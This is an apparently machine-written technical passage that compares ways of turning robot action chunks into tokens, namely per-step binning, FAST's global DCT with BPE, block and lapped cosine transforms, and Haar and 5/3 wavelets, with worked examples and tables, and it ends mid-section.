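# Wavelets and windowed transforms for robot action tokens, between per-step binning and the global DCT

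## How robot policies turn motion into tokens

Action tokenization converts a robot's continuous movements into a sequence of discrete symbols, so that a language model can learn to produce movements the same way it produces text. It is used in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and output commands for the robot. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name for models made by taking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and training it further on robot demonstrations. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term a little more widely, for any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and builds on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. The survey also counts written plans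 and images of the goal as "action tokens", but here a token is always a symbol that stands for low-level motion.

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the decoder picks one, and the process repeats. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, write the rule for motion as a product, where z1 to zN are the action tokens and o stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions:

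p(z1, …, zN | o) = p(z1 | o) × p(z2 | z1, o) × … × p(zN | z1, …, zN−1, o)

Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of a human demonstration, given the true tokens before it. The motion therefore has to be written as tokens from a finite list, and generating each token takes another pass through a network with billions of parameters. Some VLAs don't turn motion into tokens. Physical Intelligence's π0 starts from random noise and turns it step by step into continuous commands, a technique known as diffusion or flow matching.

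Many policies now predict an action chunk, which is the next H commands at once. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, using a two-armed robot that took 14 numbers, seven per arm, 50 times a second. They were mainly worried about compounding error, where a small mistake carries the robot into a position that the demonstrations do not cover and its next command is likely to be worse. A policy that predicts a chunk only once every k steps has k times fewer chances to make such a mistake. Chunks also help with pauses in the demonstrations, since a policy that receives only the current observation has no information about how long the robot has already been waiting.

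The robot need not execute the whole chunk. *PACE* (2026) defines the execution horizon as the number of predicted actions the robot executes before it queries the policy again. The remaining predictions go unused. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied the chunk length and the execution horizon for a later model of the π0 line on tasks with moving objects. On their two simulated benchmarks, one-second chunks worked best (25 steps at 25 Hz, 30 steps at 30 Hz). On a real conveyor belt, the best execution horizon was 5 steps for an early checkpoint of the policy and 15 for a later one. That policy generates its actions by flow matching, so the result concerns chunks in general and doesn't bear directly on tokens. One second is also a common chunk length for tokenized policies, and all the token counts below assume it.

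### Binning

The simplest way to turn a number into a token is to round it. Binning divides the range of each action dimension, such as a joint angle or the opening of the gripper, into a fixed number of equal intervals, usually 256, and replaces each value with the index of its interval. RT-2 represented an action as eight integers: one flag for ending the episode, three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. One of the two vision-language models RT-2 was built on already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. In the other, Brohan and colleagues overwrote the 256 least-used tokens with action tokens.

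OpenVLA (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, uses the same method, except that its 256 bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data. Otherwise, a few outlying commands would stretch the range and make every bin coarser.

Per-step binning turns a chunk of H steps in D dimensions into H × D tokens. One arm with 7 dimensions at 20 Hz needs 140 tokens for a second of motion, and two arms with 14 dimensions in total at 50 Hz need 700. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) still uses this scheme, with H × 7 binned tokens per chunk, but predicts them in parallel rather than from left to right.

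Per-step binning is attractive partly because its token sequence is easy to read. If tokens are numbered from zero, dividing a token's number by D, the number of action dimensions, gives the time step as the quotient and the dimension as the remainder, both also counted from zero. In a 7-dimension chunk, token 100 holds the third dimension of the fifteenth step. Changing that token changes the decoded motion only in that dimension at that step.

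### Why the model ends up copying

Long sequences are slow, but Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, found a worse problem with binning, which they isolated in a toy task without a robot. They trained a small autoregressive transformer to predict the smooth curve (a cubic spline) through four random points. They binned the curve into 256 levels and repeated the training with curves sampled at 25 to 800 steps. The prediction error was low at the coarse rates but climbed steeply as the sampling rate rose, even though the curves were no more complicated, until the model just repeated the first value for the whole curve.

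Their explanation starts with the training objective, under which a model can learn from a token only in proportion to the information it adds to the earlier ones. For a smooth curve, that information goes to zero as the time steps shrink. As a rough illustration, suppose a curve climbs steadily through all 256 levels. With 25 samples, it rises by more than ten levels per sample, so predicting no change is always wrong. With 800 samples, it rises by about a third of a level per sample, so the same prediction is right roughly two times in three and otherwise off by one level. During training, the model is given the true previous token, so it can reach a low loss by copying that token without using the four points. When the model generates a curve by itself, the previous token is its own output, and repeated copying produces a flat line.

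Real robots showed a similar failure. Policies that Pertsch and colleagues trained on binned one-second chunks made no progress at clearing a table (20 Hz) or folding T-shirts (50 Hz). Pertsch and colleagues also cite OpenVLA, which did well on low-rate datasets but struggled with DROID, a large and varied collection of demonstrations recorded at 15 Hz. This example is weaker because Kim and colleagues, who trained OpenVLA, attributed its low token accuracy on DROID to the dataset's diversity. They dropped DROID for the last third of training and suggested giving it more weight or using a larger model. OpenVLA also predicted one action at a time, so its output sequence contained no earlier time step to copy.

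### FAST step by step

FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization) compresses the action chunk before the model predicts it. The tokenizer first normalizes each action dimension so that the 1st percentile of the training data maps to −1 and the 99th to 1. This puts robots with different ranges of movement on one scale, and using percentiles keeps rare extreme commands from determining that scale.

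Next comes the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which engineers know from JPEG image compression. FAST applies it to each dimension separately, over the whole chunk. Write A(t, d) for the normalized value of dimension d at step t, with t running from 0 to H − 1. The transform replaces these H values by H coefficients, for k from 0 to H − 1:

C(k, d) = Σ A(t, d) · cos( (π / H) · (t + ½) · k ), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

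FAST also multiplies the sum by a constant, √(1/H) for k = 0 and √(2/H) for every other k. These factors make the transform orthonormal, so it preserves the sum of squares, and the same scaled cosines, weighted by their coefficients, add up exactly to the original motion. Each coefficient is the amount of one basis shape in the chunk. C(0, d) is the average value of dimension d, up to a constant factor. C(1, d) is the amount of half a cosine wave, a single slow swing from one side to the other. In general, C(k, d) is the amount of a cosine with k half-waves, which has a frequency of k/2 Hz in a one-second chunk. Smooth movement consists mostly of low frequencies.

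FAST then multiplies every coefficient by a rounding scale of 10 and rounds to the nearest integer. This is the only step that loses detail, and it turns small coefficients into zeros. For a joint that moves at constant speed from −1 to 1 in 20 steps, binning gives 20 different tokens. Calculated by hand, the scaled and rounded coefficients for the same movement are 0, −27, 0, −3, 0, −1, 0, −1, and then twelve zeros. The four nonzero integers describe the whole movement with a small error.

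The result is a table of H × D integers, which FAST flattens into a sequence by taking the lowest-frequency coefficient of every dimension, then the next lowest, and so on. Pertsch and colleagues chose this order over finishing one dimension before starting the next because robots behaved more stably when the policy predicted the overall shape of the movement before its details.

At this point, a 7-dimension chunk at 20 Hz is still 140 integers, most of them zero. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a lossless method that language models also use for text, shortens the sequence. It starts with one symbol for each integer, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in the training data, gives that pair its own symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary holds 1,024 symbols. (*SCALE* (2026) lists 2,048 for π0-FAST, the version of π0 that predicts FAST tokens.) A long run of zeros can become a single token.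 *ActionPiece* (2026) notes that the frequency basis is fixed and only the BPE vocabulary comes from data.

Pertsch and colleagues also trained policies without BPE. These policies still beat binning on table clearing and shirt folding, so the DCT helps by itself, but they did worse than the full method. The researchers attribute this to the many repeated zeros, which dilute the learning signal and require the model to generate hundreds of tokens.

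Decoding runs the steps backwards, from tokens to integers to coefficients to motion, and fails if the predicted tokens do not unpack into exactly H × D integers. Training a vocabulary for a new robot takes a few minutes. The released FAST+ tokenizer makes this step optional, because its vocabulary was already trained on about a million one-second chunks of motion from many kinds of robot.

In the spline task, the same small transformer trained on DCT-compressed targets kept its error low at every sampling rate. For robot data, Pertsch and colleagues counted the average number of tokens per one-second chunk, with both methods at comparable reconstruction error:

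| Dataset | Control rate | Action dimensions | Tokens with FAST | Tokens with binning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 5 Hz | 7 | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| DROID | 15 Hz | 7 | 29 | 105 | 3.6 |
| Table clearing | 20 Hz | 7 | 28 | 140 | 5.0 |
| Shirt folding (two arms) | 50 Hz | 14 | 53 | 700 | 13.2 |

The number of tokens from binning grows in proportion to the control rate, while the number from FAST hardly changes. FAST produces about as many tokens at 15 Hz as at 20 Hz, and still under 30 per arm at 50 Hz. Pertsch and colleagues infer that FAST approximates the complexity of the movement, whatever the recording rate. Of these four datasets, only shirt folding reaches the tenfold compression over earlier tokenizers that Physical Intelligence advertises. At 5 Hz, FAST cuts the token count by less than half.

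Short sequences matter for speed as well as for learning. On an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, π0 with FAST took about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk of actions, typically 30 to 60 tokens, while the flow-matching π0 took about 100 milliseconds. The FAST version therefore took 12 to 25 milliseconds per token, a slight overestimate because the total includes processing the images. At that rate, the 700 binned tokens for one second of shirt folding would take about 9 to 17 seconds to generate.

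### What the shorter sequence costs

Per-step binning gives each joint a separate token at each time step. The DCT instead represents each joint's motion over the whole chunk as a sum of cosines, with one coefficient per frequency. Changing a coefficient therefore changes the joint's motion throughout the chunk, except at isolated steps where that coefficient's cosine is zero.

BPE can then merge a frequent combination of elbow, wrist and gripper coefficients into one token, because flattening places coefficients of different joints next to each other. Tokens also cover different numbers of coefficients, so identifying which ones the tenth token of a FAST sequence covers requires decoding the nine tokens before it.

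FAST tokens still run in order from coarse to fine. Chan and Kao tested this by overwriting tokens while π0-FAST was running. They translated a direction, such as left, into FAST tokens, forced the first few into the sequence and let the policy complete the rest. The instruction didn't specify which of four blocks to pick up. With one forced token, the arm went to the intended block in 38% of trials, and with two it did so in all of them. As they moved the two-token window later in the sequence, the arm still picked up a block, but its choice matched the forced direction less and less. The early tokens evidently carry the broad direction of the whole chunk, which is useful for steering but doesn't show what the arm will do in the chunk's last third of a second.

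The mismatch with time also affects execution. Pertsch and colleagues trained their DROID policy to predict 15 steps, and the robot carried out either 8 or all 15 before querying the policy again. With binning, a policy that needs only 8 steps could stop after 8 × 7 = 56 tokens. With a global DCT, which spans the whole chunk, even the first command depends on coefficients of every frequency, and no coefficient describes only the seven steps that the robot will discard.

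Learned tokenizers, such as the one in *FASTer* (2025), replace the DCT's cosines with a trained encoder, so training determines what each code means. Fixed transforms range from binning, whose basis shapes last one step, to the global DCT, whose basis shapes last the whole chunk. Shapes of intermediate length are easy to construct. Can they keep most of FAST's compression while still tying each coefficient to a known interval of the motion?

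## Transforms whose coefficients are local in time

Two counts measure how local a transform is. The first, a coefficient's support, is the number of time steps that change when the coefficient changes. If the support is short, a person inspecting the coefficient can tell which part of the motion it affects. The second is the number of coefficients that affect the command at one time step. If this number is low, the robot's next command depends on only a few of the policy's predictions. Both are counted within a single action dimension, because the candidate transforms, like the DCT in FAST, treat each dimension separately.

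The counts are linked. Imagine a grid with one row per coefficient and one column per time step, and put a mark wherever the coefficient affects the step. Adding up the marks row by row gives the supports, and adding them up column by column gives the coefficients per step, so the totals are equal. When a transform has exactly as many coefficients as steps, the averages are equal too. In a 32-step chunk, both counts are 1 for binning and 32 for the global DCT. (At this chunk length, none of the DCT's cosines happens to be zero at a step.)

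### Time resolution against frequency resolution

The drawback of a short support is that a short shape cannot have a precise frequency. For example, wrist oscillations at 2 Hz and 2.5 Hz are half a cycle apart after one second and easy to distinguish. In 160 milliseconds they complete 0.32 and 0.4 of a cycle, and both look like a gentle bend.

The uncertainty relation makes this exact. Take a window g, treat its squared height as a distribution over time, and call the standard deviation σt. The squared magnitude of its Fourier transform gives a spread in frequency, σf, in the same way. Then

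σt × σf ≥ 1 / (4π) ≈ 0.08

Only the bell-shaped Gaussian curve reaches this limit. At 50 Hz one step lasts 20 milliseconds, and a window with that time spread has a frequency spread of at least 4 Hz.

The spacing of the DCT's frequencies follows a similar rule. N samples at F samples per second last N/F seconds, and their N cosines have frequencies F/(2N) Hz apart, so duration times spacing is always one half. At 50 Hz, a one-second chunk has frequencies 0.5 Hz apart, and a block of 8 steps, which lasts 160 milliseconds, has frequencies 3.125 Hz apart.

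Engineers often draw a transform's coefficients as tiles on a map with time along one side and frequency along the other. One second of motion at 50 Hz fills a rectangle 1 second wide and 25 Hz high, since 25 Hz is the highest frequency that 50 samples per second can represent. Fifty coefficients divide it into fifty tiles, each with an area of one half. Binning makes each tile 20 milliseconds wide and 25 Hz high, while the global DCT makes each tile 1 second wide and 0.5 Hz high. Local transforms also use fifty tiles, but in other proportions. The tiles are only approximate, because no waveform has sharp limits in both time and frequency.

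### Cosines on separate blocks

The easiest way to shorten the DCT's support is to cut the chunk into blocks of N steps and transform each one separately, as JPEG does with squares of 8 by 8 pixels. For block b, with n counting the steps inside it from 0 to N − 1, the coefficients are

C(b, k, d) = c(k) · Σ A(bN + n, d) · cos( (π / N) · (n + ½) · k ), summed over n

This is FAST's formula with N in place of H, and c(k) stands for FAST's scaling factors. Each coefficient affects the N steps of its own block, and each step depends on the N coefficients of its block.

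A designer can choose any degree of locality between FAST and binning by setting the block length N. With N = H there is one block, and the transform is the global DCT that FAST uses. With N = 1 each coefficient is the value at one step, so rounding the coefficients amounts to binning.

Blocks work badly for movements that last longer than a block. At FAST's rounding scale of 10, a global DCT represents a joint moving at constant speed from −1 to 1 over 32 steps with four nonzero coefficients. Four 8-step blocks need eight, because each block needs one for its average and one for its slope. Since each block is rounded separately, the reconstructed joint position can also jump slightly where blocks meet. The same effect causes the visible squares in heavily compressed JPEG images.

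### Why ordinary overlapping windows produce too many numbers

Windows that overlap and fade out gradually avoid hard borders. The short-time Fourier transform does this by sliding a window g of L steps along the signal in hops of M steps and taking the Fourier transform of each windowed piece:

S(m, k, d) = Σ A(t, d) · g(t − mM) · e^(−2πikt/L), summed over t

The short-time Fourier transform is useful for displaying a signal but poorly suited to compressing it, because its windows overlap. If each window covers 16 steps and starts 8 steps after the last, it yields 16 independent real numbers for every 8 new steps, or two per step. For a 32-step chunk, a policy would have to predict about 64 numbers per dimension before any compression, compared with 32 for binning. Its predictions could also be inconsistent with each other, since most sets of 64 numbers are not the transform of any motion.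 The decoder would then have to output a motion that matches them only approximately.

An obvious remedy is to space the windows and frequencies further apart until one number per step remains. The Balian–Low theorem shows that a smooth window can't survive this. Take copies of a window g, shifted by multiples of a time a and multiplied by complex waves at multiples of a frequency b, with a × b = 1. This is the spacing that leaves no redundancy. If these copies form an orthonormal basis, then at least one of the following integrals is infinite, where ĝ is the Fourier transform of g:

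∫ t² |g(t)|² dt or ∫ f² |ĝ(f)|² df

In other words, the window has an unlimited spread in time or in frequency. A rectangular window, for example, ends sharply in time, but its spectrum decays so slowly that the frequency integral diverges. The theorem applies to continuous signals of unlimited length. In a 32-step chunk both spreads are finite, so the theorem suggests that windows of this kind will be poor there but doesn't strictly rule them out.

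Audio engineers had the same problem. Princen and Bradley (1986), in *Analysis/Synthesis Filter Bank Design Based on Time Domain Aliasing Cancellation*, noted that a transform with overlapping windows always distorts the signal within each window if it produces no more coefficients than there are samples. Only rectangular windows exactly as long as the hop avoid this, and they split the signal into separate blocks again. Princen and Bradley designed the windows so that the distortion cancels when the decoder adds neighbouring windows together.

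### The MDCT and how its errors cancel

The modified discrete cosine transform (MDCT), which MP3 uses for sound, is the best-known transform of this kind. Each window covers 2N steps but produces only N coefficients, and the next window begins N steps later. With n counting steps from the start of the window, and u(b) as the step at which window b starts,

X(b, k, d) = √(2/N) · Σ w(n) · A(u(b) + n, d) · cos( (π / N) · (n + ½ + N/2) · (k + ½) ), summed over n = 0, …, 2N − 1

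Here k runs from 0 to N − 1, and w(n) is a symmetric weight that rises from near zero to near one and falls again. A common choice is w(n) = sin( π(n + ½) / (2N) ).

N coefficients aren't enough to recover the 2N values in a single window. The inverse transform returns the weighted signal mixed with a time-reversed copy of itself. This copy is subtracted in the first half of the window and added in the second half. The second half of one window overlaps the first half of the next, so the two windows' copies have opposite signs there.

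The arithmetic takes only a few lines. Choose two steps in the overlap that mirror each other around its middle, and let their true values be x and y. The earlier window gives x the weight p and y the weight q. The later window rises where the earlier one falls, so it gives x the weight q and y the weight p. The decoder applies the weights a second time and obtains two contributions to the first of these steps:

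from the earlier window: p · (p·x + q·y) = p²·x + pq·y

from the later window: q · (q·x − p·y) = q²·x − pq·y

The terms with y cancel, leaving (p² + q²) · x, which equals x as long as p² + q² = 1. Apart from symmetry, this is the only condition on the window, and the sine window meets it. (Princen and Bradley scaled their transform differently, so their condition is p² + q² = 2.) Rounding makes the otherwise exact cancellation only nearly exact.

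Princen and Bradley's first version alternated between cosines in one window and sines in the next. A year later, *Subband/Transform coding using filter bank designs based on time domain aliasing cancellation* (Princen, Johnson and Bradley, 1987) described an "oddly stacked" version, which is the MDCT. It avoids the Balian–Low problem because it uses real cosines with a carefully chosen starting phase, while the theorem concerns complex waves. *Lapped Transforms for Efficient Transform/Subband Coding* presents the closely related modulated lapped transform and reports that it concentrates a signal's energy better than a DCT of the same length. For robot actions, the equivalent comparison is between an MDCT with a hop of 8 and an 8-step block DCT, so this result doesn't show that the MDCT matches a DCT over the whole chunk.

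In an MDCT with a hop of 8 steps, each coefficient affects 16 steps and each step depends on 16 coefficients, except near the ends of the chunk. Both numbers are twice those for the 8-step block DCT. A designer can shorten the overlap so that each coefficient affects fewer steps. Princen and Bradley gave two example windows for a hop of 16 steps, one overlapping its neighbours by 16 steps on each side and the other by only 4. With a hop of 8 and an overlap of 2, each coefficient would affect 10 steps. A shorter overlap makes the window's edges steeper, so the transform separates frequencies less cleanly.

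### The Haar wavelet

Block and lapped transforms use the same window length for every frequency, while wavelets use long shapes for slow movement and short ones for fast detail. Daubechies and Sweldens (1998) explain in *Factoring Wavelet Transforms into Lifting Steps* that this should compress well because, in most real signals, neighbouring samples and neighbouring frequencies resemble each other more than distant ones do.

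Mallat (1989), in *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition*, set out the general method. He described a signal as a series of approximations, each with twice the resolution of the last, and defined the wavelet coefficients as the detail that each finer approximation adds. His simplest example approximates the signal by a staircase with steps of equal length and halves that length at each level. This staircase leads to the Haar wavelet, which needs only sums and differences of neighbouring values:

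s(m) = ( x(2m) + x(2m + 1) ) / √2

d(m) = ( x(2m + 1) − x(2m) ) / √2

The transform keeps the differences d as its finest coefficients and repeats the procedure on the sums s, which form a signal half as long, until one sum is left.

Suppose a joint moves two degrees per step and then stops, so its angles are 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7. This example uses plain averages and differences, without the factors of √2, to keep the numbers simple. The first round gives the averages 2, 6, 7, 7 and the differences 2, 2, 0, 0. The second round turns those averages into 4, 7, with differences 4, 0. The third gives an overall average of 5.5 and a difference of 3. The eight coefficients are 5.5, then 3, then 4 and 0, then 2, 2, 0 and 0.

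The three zeros all belong to the second half of the motion, so the joint doesn't move during the last four steps, whatever the other five coefficients are. No similarly small group of global DCT coefficients could establish this. Changing the first fine difference would alter only the first two angles.

A full Haar transform of a 32-step chunk has five levels. It has 16 differences that each cover 2 steps, 8 that cover 4, 4 that cover 8, 2 that cover 16 and 1 that covers all 32. The remaining coefficient is the average of the whole chunk. Each step falls under one difference at each level and under the average, so six coefficients determine its value. In general, the number of coefficients that determine a step is one plus the base-2 logarithm of the chunk length, so doubling the length adds only one.

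At 50 Hz, the finest differences span 40 milliseconds and respond mainly to frequencies from 12.5 to 25 Hz. At each coarser level, the duration doubles and the width of the frequency band halves, so every tile on the time-frequency map has an area of one half. The bands are approximate because a shape made of sudden jumps contains a wide range of frequencies.

Those jumps are Haar's main weakness for robots. Mallat called the staircase approximation inconvenient because it is neither smooth nor continuous. If a tokenizer drops the finest differences in the example, the decoded angles are 2, 2, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7. The joint would stand still, jump four degrees and stand still again, even though the original motion was steady.

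### A smoother wavelet by lifting

Haar in effect predicts that each value will equal its neighbour and records the error. Prediction along a straight line would suit a moving joint better. Daubechies and Sweldens show how to build such a wavelet by lifting, a method that treats the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately. The transform first predicts each odd sample as the average of the even samples on either side and stores the error. It then adjusts the even samples, using those errors, so that the shorter signal keeps the running average of the original:

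d(m) = x(2m + 1) − ( x(2m) + x(2m + 2) ) / 2

s(m) = x(2m) + ( d(m − 1) + d(m) ) / 4

As with Haar, the procedure then repeats on s. Engineers call this the 5/3 wavelet because each s depends on five original samples and each d on three. JPEG 2000 uses it for lossless image compression.

For the joint that moves and then stops, the four finest 5/3 coefficients are 0, 1, 0 and 0. The steady movement produces zeros, as any straight line does, and the 1 marks the corner where the joint stops. Dropping that coefficient changes the decoded angles to 1, 3.125, 5.25, 6.25, 7.25, 7.125, 7 and 7. The motion now overshoots by a quarter of a degree, but it no longer has the four-degree jump.

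Decoding runs the lifting steps backwards. The decoder has s and d, so it can subtract the adjustment to get the even samples, compute the same predictions from them and add the errors to get the odd samples. This works for any prediction rule, because the encoder and the decoder compute the same prediction. The rule can even round its result, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A tokenizer could therefore bin the actions first, apply an integer version of the wavelet to the bin numbers and later recover every bin exactly. It would also have to encode any jitter in the demonstrations that is large enough to change a bin.

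Smoother wavelets have longer support, so each coefficient affects more steps. Changing one of the finest 5/3 coefficients by 1 changes five steps, by −1/8, −1/4, 3/4, −1/4 and −1/8, although the encoder computed that coefficient from only three. For Haar, the DCT and the MDCT, a coefficient changes as many steps as it is computed from, because those transforms are orthonormal. The 5/3 wavelet is symmetric but not orthonormal. Apart from Haar, no orthonormal wavelet with finite filters is symmetric, according to the University of Verona lecture slides *The lifting steps implementation*. Symmetric wavelets also work better at the ends of a signal, which matters a great deal when the signal has only 32 steps.

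The support also roughly doubles with each level. A 5/3 detail coefficient at level j spans 3 · 2^j − 1 steps, which is 5, 11, 23 and 47 steps for levels 1 to 4. By the fourth level, the support is longer than a 32-step chunk.

With any wavelet, the pattern of coefficients for a motion depends on where in the chunk the motion occurs. If the joint moves for one more step before it stops, so that its angles are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9, 9, 9, the corner falls on an even sample and all four of the finest 5/3 coefficients are zero, so only coarser coefficients record the stop. If the robot gets a new chunk every few steps, the same stop will appear at many different positions, and a policy would have to learn a different pattern of coefficients for each. Moving the stop also changes the coefficients of a global DCT, but it changes all of them gradually. Only binning avoids the problem, because its tokens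 shift with the motion.

### The counts for a 32-step chunk

The following counts come from the definitions above and assume that every transform stays within the chunk.

| Transform | Steps that one coefficient affects | Coefficients that affect one step |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | 1 | 1 |
| Haar, three levels | 2, 4 or 8 | 4 |
| Haar, all five levels | 2 to 32 | 6 |
| Block DCT, 8 steps | 8 | 8 |
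| 5/3 wavelet, three levels | 5 to 23 (3 at the very end) | about 9 on average |
| MDCT, hop of 8 | 16 (12 in the first and last windows) | 16 (8 in the first and last four steps) |
| Global DCT | 32 | 32 |

A wavelet transform ties the fine detail of a motion to known moments, but not its overall course. In a full Haar transform, the finest half of the coefficients affect only two steps each, compared with eight for each coefficient in an 8-step block DCT. The two coarsest coefficients, however, are as global as any in FAST. They hold the average position over the chunk and the difference between its halves, so an error in either one displaces the arm at every step. For a slow reach across a table, they are also likely to be the largest coefficients.

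A designer can avoid global coefficients by stopping the Haar transform early. After three levels, the chunk consists of four averages over 8 steps each and the differences within those stretches, so each coefficient affects only its own 8 steps. But the transform can then no longer use longer shapes to capture slow movement and, like the block DCT, needs a separate average for every stretch, even if the joint hardly moves.

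### Choosing the tiling for each motion

A motion may include a long, smooth reach followed by a brief contact. Long windows suit the reach and short ones suit the contact, so no single window length is ideal. In *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection*, Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992) proposed choosing a transform for each signal from a large library.

They described two such libraries. One consists of windowed sines or cosines, closely related to the MDCT, in which any two neighbouring windows can merge into one window twice as long. The other consists of wavelet packets. After the first level, an ordinary wavelet transform splits only the averages, but a wavelet packet transform can also split the differences, which divides the high frequencies into narrower bands. Each wavelet packet has three indices, for position, scale and number of oscillations.

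They recommend entropy as the search's measure of how concentrated the coefficients are. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is a coefficient's share of the total energy (its square divided by the sum of all the squares). It is zero if one coefficient holds all the energy and highest if every coefficient has the same size. All bases in a library preserve energy, so their entropies are comparable.

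For windows, the search starts with the shortest ones. It compares the cost of each neighbouring pair with that of a single window over the same stretch, keeps the lower-cost option, then repeats this with pairs of the resulting stretches until it reaches the whole signal. Coifman and Wickerhauser applied this search to a recording of part of the word "armadillo", and it chose window lengths that followed the changing frequencies of the speech. On a robot demonstration, it would presumably choose short windows around a grasp and long ones elsewhere, though that is a conjecture.

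The number of possible tilings grows very fast with signal length. If a signal of a given length has A tilings, one twice as long has 1 + A², because it can either stay whole or split into two halves that are tiled independently. A single sample has 1 tiling, so signals of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps have 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. The search over a 32-step chunk still needs only 31 comparisons.

The harder problem for a policy that outputs tokens is that the decoder must know which tiling the encoder chose. Specifying one of 458,330 options takes about 19 bits, or two tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, for each action dimension. Forbidding windows shorter than 4 steps leaves 26 options, which fit in 5 bits. The policy would have to predict the tiling before the coefficients, and a wrong prediction would change the meaning of every coefficient after it. The search is also sensitive to where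 a movement begins within the chunk, so two nearly identical demonstrations can receive different tilings.

Audio coders choose from far fewer tilings. MP3 switches between long and short windows, using short ones for sudden sounds such as castanets. A robot tokenizer could do the same with one extra symbol per chunk. Alternatively, it could search for the one tiling that works best on average over the training data. Coifman and Wickerhauser also describe this extension to groups of signals. The tiling would then be fixed, like the cosines in FAST, and the policy would not have to predict an extra symbol.

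### What short chunks do to these transforms

Most of these methods come from audio and image processing, where a signal has thousands of samples and its ends hardly matter. An action chunk has only 15 to 50 steps, so the ends make up a large part of the signal.

Any shape that reaches past the end of the chunk needs values that don't exist. Treating them as zeros creates a false jump unless the joint's position there is zero. Repeating the chunk from the beginning creates one unless the joint finishes where it started. Mallat continues the signal as its own mirror image, which avoids the jump but makes a moving joint appear to reverse direction. The cosines of the ordinary DCT mirror the signal in the same way. Haar needs no extension when the number of steps is a power of two, because its pairs never cross the ends.

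The 5/3 wavelet needs a rule for the chunk boundary. In a 32-step chunk, step 31 has no even neighbour on its right, so mirroring predicts that it will equal step 30. If the joint is still moving, this leaves a nonzero coefficient at the end of the chunk, even when the movement is steady. Since lifting works with any prediction rule, a designer can instead predict step 31 by extending the line through steps 28 and 30, which makes the coefficient zero for a steady movement.

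Lapped transforms are harder to apply to action chunks. In a song, every window overlaps one before it and one after it, so the cancellation continues throughout the recording. A robot often discards the end of a chunk and switches to a newly predicted chunk, so each chunk has to be decodable by itself. If the windows run past both ends of a 32-step chunk, covering it takes five windows of 8 coefficients, or 40 coefficients in all. Cutting the outer windows off sharply at the ends of the chunk keeps the total at 32, but the first window then represents the start of the chunk badly, because its cosines are all close to zero there.

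In a hand calculation with a hop of 8, a sine window and a rounding scale of 10, an inner window represents a joint holding still at the value 1 with a single nonzero coefficient of size 28. The cut-off first window needs eight, of sizes 31, 6, 6, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If the first window instead uses the ordinary DCT's cosines, which do not fade at the start, the sizes change to 32, 4, 2 and five zeros, and the cancellation with the second window still works. An MDCT taken from an audio library without this change would therefore use extra tokens at the beginning of every chunk, where the robot takes its next commands.

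Chunk length is also a difficulty, because wavelets halve the signal at each level and robot chunks are rarely powers of two. The one-second chunks that Pertsch and colleagues used had 5, 15, 20 or 50 steps, depending on the robot. Twenty steps can be halved evenly twice, 50 only once and 15 not at all. Padding 50 steps to 64 by repeating the last value makes the chunk 28% longer, although most of the added coefficients are zero. Lifting can also handle odd lengths without padding, by allowing one more even-numbered sample than odd-numbered ones. It splits 15 steps into 8 averages and 7 differences, and the 8 averages can then be halved evenly down to one. Block DCTs are more flexible because a DCT can have any length. For example, 50 steps can be divided into five blocks of 10.

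The control rate limits how local a transform can be. A block of 8 steps lasts 160 milliseconds at 50 Hz but 533 milliseconds at 15 Hz, which is more than half of a one-second chunk. At 5 Hz, the whole chunk has only 5 steps, so there are few block sizes between one step and the whole chunk. Fast robots, such as the 50 Hz two-armed shirt folder, allow the widest range of block sizes, and FAST also saves the most tokens over binning on these robots.

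## How much compression locality costs

A chunk of 32 steps has 32 values in each action dimension, and every non-redundant transform, local or global, turns them into 32 coefficients. The data shrink only after the transform, when many coefficients round to zero or follow a pattern that BPE can merge and the policy can predict. The compression lost to locality therefore depends on how many more coefficients a local transform leaves nonzero after rounding than a global one does, and on how hard those extra coefficients are to predict.

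Orthonormal transforms are easy to compare at a single rounding scale, because a rounding error of a given size in the coefficients produces the same total squared error in the motion whichever transform the tokenizer uses. Flierl's lecture slides *Transform Coding* describe such a transform as a rotation of the coordinate system, which redistributes the energy (the sum of squares) among the coefficients without changing the total.

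### A ramp and a jump

The following example uses 8 steps, orthonormal transforms and FAST's rounding scale of 10. One joint moves at constant speed from 0 to 1. Another command, such as a gripper's, jumps from 0 to 1 at the sixth step or at the fifth. These are the rounded coefficients, calculated by hand and listed from coarse to fine:

| Motion | DCT | Haar |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp from 0 to 1 | 14, −9, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14, 8, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
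| Jump at the sixth step | 11, −12, 5, 2, −4, 1, 2, −2 | 11, 11, 0, 5, 0, 0, 7, 0 |
| Jump at the fifth step | 14, −13, 0, 4, 0, −3, 0, 3 | 14, 14, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The DCT represents the ramp with three nonzero coefficients, while Haar needs all eight because none of its basis functions slope, so it has to build the ramp from small steps. Neighbouring values on the ramp differ by 1/7, so each of Haar's four finest coefficients is (1/7)/√2 ≈ 0.101, which rounds to 1 after scaling. BPE could merge these four 1s if the demonstrations often contained this exact speed.

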